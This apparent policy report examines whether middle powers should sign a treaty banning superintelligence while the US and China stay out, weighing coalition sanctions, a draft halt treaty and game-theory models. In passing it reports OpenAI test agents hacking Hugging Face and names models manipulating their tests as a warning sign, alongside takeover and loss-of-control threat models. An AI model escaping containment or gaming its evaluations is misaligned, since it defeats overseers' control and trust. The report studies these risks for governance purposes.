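# Why middle powers might join a treaty restricting superintelligence while the superpowers stay outside

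## Who the middle powers are and what they would be joining

Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains that matter economically or strategically. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026. People who want governments to prevent it have two main fears. The first is loss of control, where AI systems might come to act outside human direction and people could not regain control. The second is that the systems might obey and give the state that owns them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor could resist it.

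The United States and China, the two superpowers in this report, lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems. A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would aim mainly at work inside those two countries, and neither government has offered to sign one. Other states could still conclude such a treaty among themselves, leaving the superpowers as non-parties (states that have not joined). Some people think these states should do so, while others think it would waste what little influence they have.

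In 2026 President Donald Trump began calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because he dislikes the word "artificial". When the American and Chinese governments announced a new dialogue in September, the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. American officials who speak of "super intelligence" therefore usually mean chatbots and targeting software as much as anything this report would call superintelligence.

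### A mixed group of states

There is no agreed list of middle powers. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the idea to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who described a class of states between the great and the small, each strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a role in the new United Nations. Analysts have since tried to define the category by population or GDP without agreeing on a threshold, and governments partly choose the label for themselves. Patrick suggests that it could include most G20 members other than the United States and China. Some of them would reject the label. India expects to become a great power, and Russia, with its nuclear arsenal and permanent seat on the UN Security Council, thinks it already is one.

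A narrower definition is more useful for a treaty on superintelligence. Here, a middle power is a state with real economic, diplomatic or technological weight that cannot compete alone in a race to superintelligence. This definition includes several places without their own G20 seat, among them the Netherlands, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria. Middle powers in this sense have rather little in common.

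Some middle powers supply the hardware for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, South Korean firms dominate the fast memory used alongside those chips, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and tools that the factories need. Each is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. These states could hamper a superpower by withholding these supplies. But they also earn a great deal from selling to one, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, which Patrick says neither wishes to endanger. China claims Taiwan, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so even its signature on a treaty would be a diplomatic problem.

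Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, and Britain and France can also veto UN Security Council resolutions. Their arsenals give them a reason to worry about superintelligence, since a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, be able to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Of the three, Britain has the strongest tradition in AI research, but its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

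The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have state funds that invest in AI companies and cheap power that attracts data centres, the warehouses of chips that developers use to train and run AI. These data centres depend on advanced American chips, which need an export licence from the US government. A treaty limiting the largest training projects would hurt the industry that the two Gulf governments hope will replace oil.

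Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria each have more than 200 million people and little frontier AI, so they would give up almost no research by joining. They could, however, lose access to foreign systems or the goodwill of whoever supplies them. Their membership could bring the treaty legitimacy, votes in international bodies and large markets. Patrick describes Brazil as keeping close economic ties with both superpowers and treating neither relationship as exclusive. Joining a treaty that one superpower disliked could make that harder.

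Given such differences, Patrick expects shifting subsets of middle powers to join particular projects rather than form a united front. A treaty on superintelligence would have to attract both states that can withhold chips and states whose only stake is their dependence on others, and terms that suit one group may deter the other.

### What a treaty would forbid and what it would leave alone

A restricting treaty would limit the making of the most powerful systems. It would not ban AI. Its central rule would probably be a ceiling on training, the process in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well. Regulators can put a figure on training by counting the arithmetic operations involved. A common rule of thumb is

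operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data,

so a model with 100 billion parameters that a company trains on 10 trillion fragments of text takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Law already uses such figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, although crossing that line brings extra duties and no prohibition. A treaty would turn a line of this sort into a limit that nobody in a member state could lawfully cross. Computation is attractive as a yardstick because it leaves physical traces: a very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

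A fixed ceiling would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. A limit that is safe one year may permit something dangerous a few years later. The members would have to lower the ceiling from time to time, restrict some of the research that makes it obsolete, or both. The research that most worries advocates of a ban is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which then do the same. In his *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, called on every country to halt that work in particular. He also asked for licences before a company develops or releases a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of non-compliant companies from national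 markets. These are demands for national law, but a treaty could commit its members to them.

Aguirre would not restrict AI that counts as a controllable tool, including AI for scientific discovery and medicine. Hospitals could still use software to read scans, and banks could still use it to look for fraud. The leading systems are harder to classify because they are general. The model that drafts a company's contracts may also be a step towards superintelligence, and a treaty must either restrict it or allow it.

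The members would also have to choose whether to forbid only domestic development above the ceiling or also the use of foreign models trained above it, and this second choice matters even more to their budgets. If they forbade only development, their citizens might go on renting stronger models from America or downloading them from China. This would cost most middle powers little, but it would not restrain any important developer. Forbidding use as well would deny the superpowers' companies some customers and the members' own firms the best tools on the market.

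### The economics of shared restraint

People arguing over a treaty often use a few ideas from economics about situations in which everyone would gain if everyone held back.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a household that refused to help pay for it. Safety from a runaway superintelligence would be a global public good, because if nobody builds one, every country escapes the danger, whether or not it signed a treaty.

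That tempts governments to free-ride. A government that expected others to restrict AI could stay out of the treaty, keep its laboratories open and be just as safe as if it had joined.

A treaty can also cause leakage, where restricted activity shifts from members to non-parties and offsets part of what the members gave up. If a town bans the sale of fireworks, for example, its residents can still buy them in the next town. Engineers, investors and data centres can all move across borders, though some can move faster than others.

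The most awkward of these ideas for a treaty without the superpowers is the weakest-link good, a shared benefit that depends on the least restrained actor. The locked front door of a block of flats protects forty households until one of them props it open. The contrast with an ordinary public good is easy to write down. Let *r* stand for a state's restraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For many public goods the contributions add up, and the total is

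r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

For a weakest-link good the result is

min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

where the minimum runs over the states that are able to do the damage. If the United States and China can build superintelligence and neither holds back, the minimum is zero, however many other governments sign.

In climate policy, partial participation still helps. The United States stayed away from the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, but the 194 nations that came still reached twenty-nine agreements by consensus, by Patrick's count. Every tonne of carbon dioxide those countries avoid emitting helps, however much the United States emits. If the weakest-link picture is right, partial participation in a treaty on superintelligence brings no such benefit. But that picture is too stark because it treats safety as all or nothing. Fewer developers might mean a slower race, which might leave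 time to make the systems safer. That benefit depends on whether the states that drop out of the race were ever serious contenders, and on whether their best people move to countries still in it.

### Where the superpowers stand in December 2026

The American government has repeatedly opposed international control of AI. At the start of September, a White House official announced that the US would press the G20 not to set up new bodies to oversee the technology (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A week earlier, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies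 (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026).

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Because the testing would stay under American control, it is consistent with Trump's refusal of any international scheme.

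China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips and minerals. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes Xi using the launch to promote China's open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, as a challenge to American influence. An organisation built around sharing these models spreads the capability that a treaty against superintelligence would have to limit. But China is also considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models.

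Chinese writing about the danger has become much blunter. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay contains no call to slow down, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what advocates of a treaty most want to forbid.

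The US and Chinese governments do talk to each other about AI. On the morning of their Washington summit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, however, urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House did not define an incident, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

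They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in two settings. In one, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a three-way "peace declaration". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that it reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought, promised undated talks on nuclear risks, and covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The article reports nothing in it on AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

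Trump and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", though China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little. He described their position more modestly in an interview with NBC News, summarised by Emarat Al Youm (2026), saying that he and Xi were very interested in the technology and thought that controls, even minimal ones, were a good thing.

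A rule about who gives the order to fire is worth having, but a country could follow it and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, and three days before the summit the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. No account of the meeting mentions a limit on training or on self-improving systems. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Washington has asked that gathering not to create any new oversight of AI.

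### Why sign at all

Most middle powers could not build superintelligence if they tried. If Brazil or Indonesia promised not to build it, no existing project would stop, and a similar promise by Britain or France might only lead researchers to move to California. If safety depends on the least restrained country, as the weakest-link picture assumes, a treaty made up of such promises would not reduce the danger, and its signatories might lose investment or anger the United States. Why, then, would a government sign, and what would signing achieve?

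Some argue that the purpose of a treaty is to bring together enough markets and chokepoints to press the superpowers to stop, rather than simply to have its members abstain. Amadori and colleagues have proposed a middle-power agreement for this purpose. Others want middle powers to seek rules that Washington and Beijing could accept. Groups of governments moved in that direction with declarations in September and November 2026, and Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

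The remaining answer is that middle powers should not sign. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman notes that smaller nations already depend dangerously on the superpowers, and he expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. People who reason from this dependence think middle powers should secure access to advanced AI, and enough bargaining power that neither superpower can take it away.

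## The case for a coalition that presses the superpowers to stop

Supporters of a coalition accept the weakest-link argument and conclude that all other countries should press the United States and China to stop. A large group of middle powers could make the two superpowers' AI programmes much more expensive by jointly restricting access to chips, markets and raw materials.

Amadori and colleagues have made this case in the most detail. They described the danger in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) and then drafted an agreement to address it.

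### How a race could end

Amadori and colleagues' model starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do the main jobs in an AI laboratory, the country with the best AI also has the best means of improving AI, so its lead should grow. If one country's systems improve by 10% a month and a rival's weaker systems improve by 5%, after a year the leader's systems will be 3.1 times as capable as they were at the start, and the rival's only 1.8 times. The gap between the monthly rates would probably widen too, since better researchers make faster progress. Amadori and colleagues expect the leader to turn this advantage into overwhelming military power.

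They think the superpowers will race for that prize unless governments set up something to prevent it, and they see three ways the race could end. One superpower might win and dominate everyone else permanently. The developers might lose control of their systems, which could kill humanity or leave it powerless for good. Or a superpower that was falling behind might attack its rival's AI programme while it still could, and start a war between major powers.

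The attack becomes more likely if the trailing side can follow the leader's progress, either because that progress is easy to predict or because the leader hides its work badly. At some point the trailing side will realise that it is about to lose permanently and that waiting only makes its position worse. Secrecy might delay that realisation, but it would also leave each side guessing about the other.

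Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached similar conclusions in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the usual premise of the case for an American race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that premise is true, a rival that cares about survival has every reason to stop the United States from getting there, by force if necessary. They also argued that a race could damage liberal democracy, in addition to the risks of war and loss of control.

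Much of this argument assumes that the leader pulls away. Followers can steal models, copy methods and hire each other's staff, and research may get harder as the easy improvements run out. If the gap stays small, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage and the laggard has less reason to attack. Amadori and colleagues do not forecast in detail what would happen if AI stopped improving before it could automate research, but they still expect new weapons that upset nuclear deterrence, mass unemployment that concentrates power, and political manipulation on a huge scale. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic influence if American and Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

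Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that the United States and China are not really racing and that American companies use the story of a race to attract money and avoid regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites this view but argues that disagreement over whether there is a race is itself dangerous, because a government that believes it is in a winner-take-all race will act on that belief even if it is wrong. Evidence that would settle the question might come too late to help.

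Some early evidence on control comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer can fail to contain a system during a test. Aguirre connects it with a UN scientific panel's warning that safeguards are "unravelling". However, the model's worst ending requires systems that nobody can switch off, and OpenAI could still switch off its agents.

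### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that expects such a race might ally with one superpower, as weaker states have often done, and hope that its patron wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager." Japan, Britain or Saudi Arabia could make this wager just by staying close to Washington and building on American AI, without announcing any new policy.

For the wager to pay, four things have to go right. The patron must reach overwhelming AI before its rival does. It must keep control of what it has built. It must avoid a war with the other major powers on the way. And having won, it must respect the independence of an ally that it no longer needs. The chance of success is therefore a product:

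P(wager pays) = P(first) × P(control) × P(no war) × P(respect),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held. A government that gave its patron an even chance of finishing first, and put 80% on each of the other three, would arrive at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. One that trusted Washington much more, with 70% for the first condition and 95% for the rest, would arrive at 60%.

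The ally controls almost none of this. It cannot inspect the patron's laboratories or prevent a war between the superpowers. The last condition is the most worrying, because the weaker partner in an ordinary alliance has something to bargain with, such as bases, markets or the threat of changing sides, and a state with superintelligence could do without all of them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes such allies as vassals who would have "absolutely no recourse".

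A poor bet may still be the best one on offer, so the wager has to be set against the coalition. Let *w* be the chance that the wager pays, *q* the chance that a coalition stops the race, and *v* the chance that the wager pays after a failed coalition has annoyed the patron. If a halt is worth as much as a well-behaved winner, and ignoring the cost of sanctions, middle powers as a group should try the coalition when

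q > (w − v) / (1 − v).

Suppose a failed coalition would halve the chance that the wager turns out well. For the pessimistic government, that chance would fall from 26% (*w*) to 13% (*v*), and it should support the coalition even if the coalition has only a 15% chance of working. The optimistic government should support it only if it has at least about a 43% chance of working. The case for the coalition is much stronger for governments that distrust both superpowers, or that think superintelligence would be hard to control whoever built it.

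Amadori and colleagues think one middle power could do little alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. The nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to retaliate against dangerous AI work. Such a threat would be "hazy", because nobody can say which experiment would trigger retaliation, and "terminal", because nuclear retaliation could not begin with a mild step. A rival might reasonably conclude that the threat was a bluff.

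### The terms of the agreement

The proposed agreement would work alongside separate rules on AI itself. Amadori and colleagues point to Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt until developers can proceed safely. Their draft would limit the size of training runs, have inspectors track advanced chips and check their use, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications. They imagined the United States and China leading the treaty. The middle-power agreement is meant for a world in which both have refused, and it aims to push them into accepting those rules.

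Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. ASML could no longer ship its chipmaking machines to a factory in Arizona, and a German insurer might lose its subscription to an American model. The agreement would therefore restrict members' use of outsiders' AI as well as their own AI development, which would make it expensive for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provide precedents for limiting trade with outsiders.

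Researchers at MIRI have argued that a halt can work without every country joining, provided that the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers are strong in chip manufacturing, but American firms design most of the best chips and run the largest cloud services, so a coalition without the United States would start with only part of that control.

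Members would agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research and a further penalty for crossing each one. If a non-member crossed an early line, members would tighten the export controls. For more dangerous work, they would sanction particular companies or officials, then impose broad embargoes, and finally isolate the country's economy completely. The superpower would know the consequences of each step beforehand, so it could stop at any of them, and the coalition would not have to improvise during a crisis.

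All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so none would be tempted to wait for another to go first. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines to the United States, Washington could put a tariff on Dutch goods and wait for the Dutch to give in. If forty countries imposed penalties together, Washington would have to retaliate against forty trading partners, and American firms and consumers would bear more of the cost with each country it punished. Acting together works less well if a superpower retaliates against the weakest members one at a time.

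Under the most extreme provision, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so any member could claim a right of self-defence against it. Exercising that right might mean sabotaging or bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

International law gives this claim little support. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. But the traditional test, which dates from a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, allows this only when the need is so urgent that there is no other choice. A training run that may produce a dangerous system in several months does not seem that urgent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council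 unanimously condemned the raid.

The members also could not solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, because a treaty does not take away the rights of states outside it, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States or China could veto that. The clause might still matter over time, since customary law can change when enough states adopt a new view of what counts as an attack. Until then it would mainly be a warning. Amadori and colleagues defend the clause by arguing that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas the winner of an AI race might leave nobody able to deter it.

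### When the agreement would begin

The agreement would not bind the first country to sign right away. Under its minimum participation clause, it would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, governments could show each other that they were willing to take part without paying for sanctions too weak to work or giving a superpower much reason to punish them.

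Neither superpower could meet both tests alone. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP but 4% of the world's population, while China has roughly 17% of each. The population test also prevents a group of rich countries from activating the agreement on its own.

The leaders who called in September 2026 for human control of the most advanced AI are a useful test group. Aguirre counts 22 countries. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatures on the day of publication, but two were Finnish and one was from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the signatories represented 20 countries, 12 of them outside the EU. These countries have not agreed to any sanctions, so the count shows only how far a group of this size would get.

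The table uses rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates. World totals are $117 trillion for GDP and 8.2 billion for population.

| Group | GDP, $ trillion | Share of world GDP | Population, millions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty countries | 18 | 15% | 500 | 6% |
| The same, with the whole EU | 29 | 25% | 780 | 9% |
| With the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea | 40 | 34% | 1,020 | 12% |
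| With the EU and India | 34 | 29% | 2,240 | 27% |
| With the EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34 | 29% | 1,770 | 21% |

If the whole EU is counted, the group meets the GDP threshold but falls far short of the population threshold. Its share of GDP would drop to roughly the threshold if the treaty measured output at local prices, as economists often do when they compare living standards. Von der Leyen's signature could not bring in France, Italy or Poland, because EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government. If only the EU countries whose own leaders signed are counted, the group meets neither threshold.

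The coalition is about 870 million people short. Wealthy allies cannot fill the gap, because Japan, Britain and South Korea would add a great deal of money and several chokepoints but only around 240 million people. India could fill it alone. Without India, the coalition would need at least four more countries, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would be enough. Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Japan and Britain would also be just enough, bringing the coalition to about 21% of the world's population, and would add more industrial leverage than the group of four.

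The 20% rule gives large developing countries strong bargaining power. India could ask for technology, money or looser rules on its own laboratories in return for joining, because the agreement might never take effect without it. An article in the Taipei Times (2026) about middle powers in general supports including such different states. It describes Europe's and Japan's economies, Canada's energy, Brazil's and Australia's resources and London's finance as complementary forms of influence that together could rival that of the United States and China.

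### How more members might turn racing into restraint

Amadori and colleagues expect that once the agreement is in force, each new member would give other countries more reason to join, because it would close its market to countries outside and open its trade in AI goods to those inside. Eventually a superpower might see that by joining it could badly damage its rival, leaving it isolated from nearly the whole world. If one superpower joined early enough, the other would have good reason to follow.

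Whether such pressure could plausibly work depends on what the superpowers want. Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each side would like both to hold back but races because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather race whatever the other does.

Give a superpower 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 1/2. Now suppose the coalition takes *c* points from any country that races. Restraint becomes better when

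p > (1 − c) / 2.

A penalty of half a point lowers the confidence required from 50% to 25%. The coalition only has to make up for some of the missing trust, so its penalty need not make racing ruinous. Inspections could make up for the rest by raising *p*.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because a superpower would prefer to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. It holds back only if the penalty, *c*, is greater than 1, the whole advantage of racing. A coalition that could stop a government racing out of fear might therefore fail to stop one racing to get ahead.

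Timing matters because the second situation may replace the first. While superintelligence looks distant and uncertain, a superpower gives up little by waiting, and diplomacy or moderate trade penalties might be enough. As its laboratories automate their research, it may come to believe that victory is close. If the reward for racing alone rises to 10, with *p* at one half, the penalty has to exceed 4. Amadori and colleagues accept that a government in this position might put up with even total economic isolation for a few years in return for permanent supremacy.

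The coalition's leverage would shrink over the same period as the superpowers built domestic replacements for Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. An early agreement could rely on trade, but a late one would rely on the threat of force, the agreement's least lawful and most dangerous provision. The proposal does not assume that governments could avoid every penalty by acting quickly. Its hope is that severe economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a stronger military deterrent.

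### A European version built on deterrence

A related proposal from 2026, called multi-sovereign deterrence, would have European states lead, with nuclear-armed France and Britain as the obvious candidates. Its members would create an international organisation to hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and develop advanced AI there under joint supervision, rather than halt its development. The organisation's early decision-making would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states in the 1950s put the industries most useful for war under a common authority.

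"Multi-sovereign" means that both the organisation and individual states could stop a dangerous project. The organisation could cut off the computing power and models it controlled, and each state would keep its own means of intervening, from shared off-switches to unilateral action in an extreme case. The members' ability to disable the organisation is meant to prevent it from becoming a tyrant. The proposal extends an earlier American idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rival powers deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

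The proposal's case for concentrating computers rests on doubts about simpler limits. It estimates that each year better training methods triple what developers can get from the same computation, and that improvements made after training triple it again, for about a ninefold gain. At that rate, after two years a fixed ceiling on training would permit abilities that once required about eighty times as much computation. The proposal also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with about 40,000 staff. If a programme that large could escape detection, so could AI research spread across ordinary data centres.

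Under this proposal, Europeans would open a coalition to anyone willing and announce early which kinds of AI development they might act to stop, while keeping the thresholds somewhat ambiguous. The hope is that officials and voters in the United States and China would see the warnings as evidence that racing endangers them too, and come to prefer joint control. Warning early is supposedly safer than warning late because it leaves time for argument.

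This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the middle-power agreement. Amadori and colleagues want precise red lines and predictable penalties, and they consider nuclear threats unreliable precisely because the line is unclear. Ambiguity lets a European government back down, but a superpower can see that too. Britain has a further difficulty because its submarines carry American-made missiles.

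### Political support

The main organisation campaigning for a ban is ControlAI, whose *Superintelligent AI* page calls for preventing human extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, is also one of Amadori's co-authors on the draft agreement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

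ControlAI has done best in the British Parliament. By December 2025, more than a hundred MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 over seventy MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The idea also has supporters inside a superpower. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain.

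Passing a national ban commits a country to much less than joining the coalition. Britain could pass Sobel's proposal and keep trading with American AI companies, whereas the middle-power agreement would require it to restrict that trade and perhaps join an embargo. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has gone as far as signing the September call, which asks for testing, shared incident reporting and work towards an international institution, but sets no penalty for countries that refuse.

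## The case for seeking rules the superpowers would accept

Some people fear superintelligence as much as Amadori and colleagues do but think a ban without the United States and China would come too early. One group wants those two countries to agree first and others to join later. Another wants governments to write common safety standards, set up an institution to apply them, and decide on a ban later.

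### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most complete version of a joint American and Chinese halt, and the middle-power agreement borrows their rules on AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both superpowers paused and ignored everyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt would therefore need both superpowers from the start and nearly every other country soon afterwards.

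Article I would forbid every party to develop superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define for this purpose as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which training run would first produce such a system, so they set the legal limits low. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists three:

- Training above 10²² operations would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
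- Nobody could put more than 10²³ operations into further training of an existing model.
- Nobody could carry out any training run above 10²⁴ operations.

Training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take six times the last limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit.

To enforce these limits, members would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. One H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the largest cluster that could escape monitoring would need

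10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

to reach the prohibited level. That is two years at full speed, or about four at the half speed that is more usual in practice. The same cluster could pass the lower, 10²² line in about two weeks, however, and members would need whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to catch an owner who did not report it.

The limit on chips would not work for long without a limit on research. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, so about five chips could do next year what sixteen do today, and in three years a single chip would be more than enough. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, but allows work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only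 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

### What other countries would get

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would decide unanimously. It would set the budget, appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips, and approve short-notice inspections and any amendments.

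Other parties would have much less say. They could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, send staff to the division that decides which research to restrict, and attend a review conference every three years. A university in Toronto would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site to train a medium-sized model. The Dutch government would need the technical body's approval before ASML could sell a chipmaking machine. TSMC would have to accept monitoring of its AI chip production or stop making AI chips.

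A few middle powers might gain seats on the council. Scher and colleagues expect that it could admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". That description would fit the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Scher and colleagues also want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and each new member would add another veto.

In return for joining, states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The greater benefit is that both superpowers would stop developing superintelligence. Unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons, the draft would apply the same training limits to the United States and China as to everyone else, though the two would have more power over decisions. For a middle power, this is still better than the Vassal's Wager in one respect, because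 neither superpower could run the council without the other's consent. However, the two could agree on decisions that harm everyone else.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the superpowers have done so, including reluctant ones. If benefits did not persuade a government, members could use economic sanctions. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, take it to the Security Council and, as a last resort, launch limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Leaving would also be hard, because a departing state would have to give a year's notice, during which the council could make sure it did not keep the means of building superintelligence.

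The middle-power agreement would threaten many of the same penalties, but with much less power behind them. Kenya or Spain could hardly hold out against the United States and China acting together, while a coalition that included Kenya and Spain would have a much harder time intimidating either superpower.

### Would the superpowers agree?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither superpower's government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a scenario in which that changes because one superpower becomes fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubts to hesitate. The two rivals then join forces against the greater threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany, and as China's Nationalists and Communists did when they suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

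These examples show that deep distrust does not always prevent cooperation. In both cases, though, the enemy had already invaded one of the partners. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and the people trying to build it work for the superpowers' companies and promise enormous benefits. MIRI concedes that the threat may not look clear or external, and expects it to become clearer with time. If the threat becomes clear only when a company is close to building superintelligence, there may be little time left for a treaty.

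Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a more modest plan in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). She argues that the superpowers only need to agree on which disasters to avoid and which warning signs should make both of them slow down. They don't need to share values or negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her warning signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in the use of computing power.

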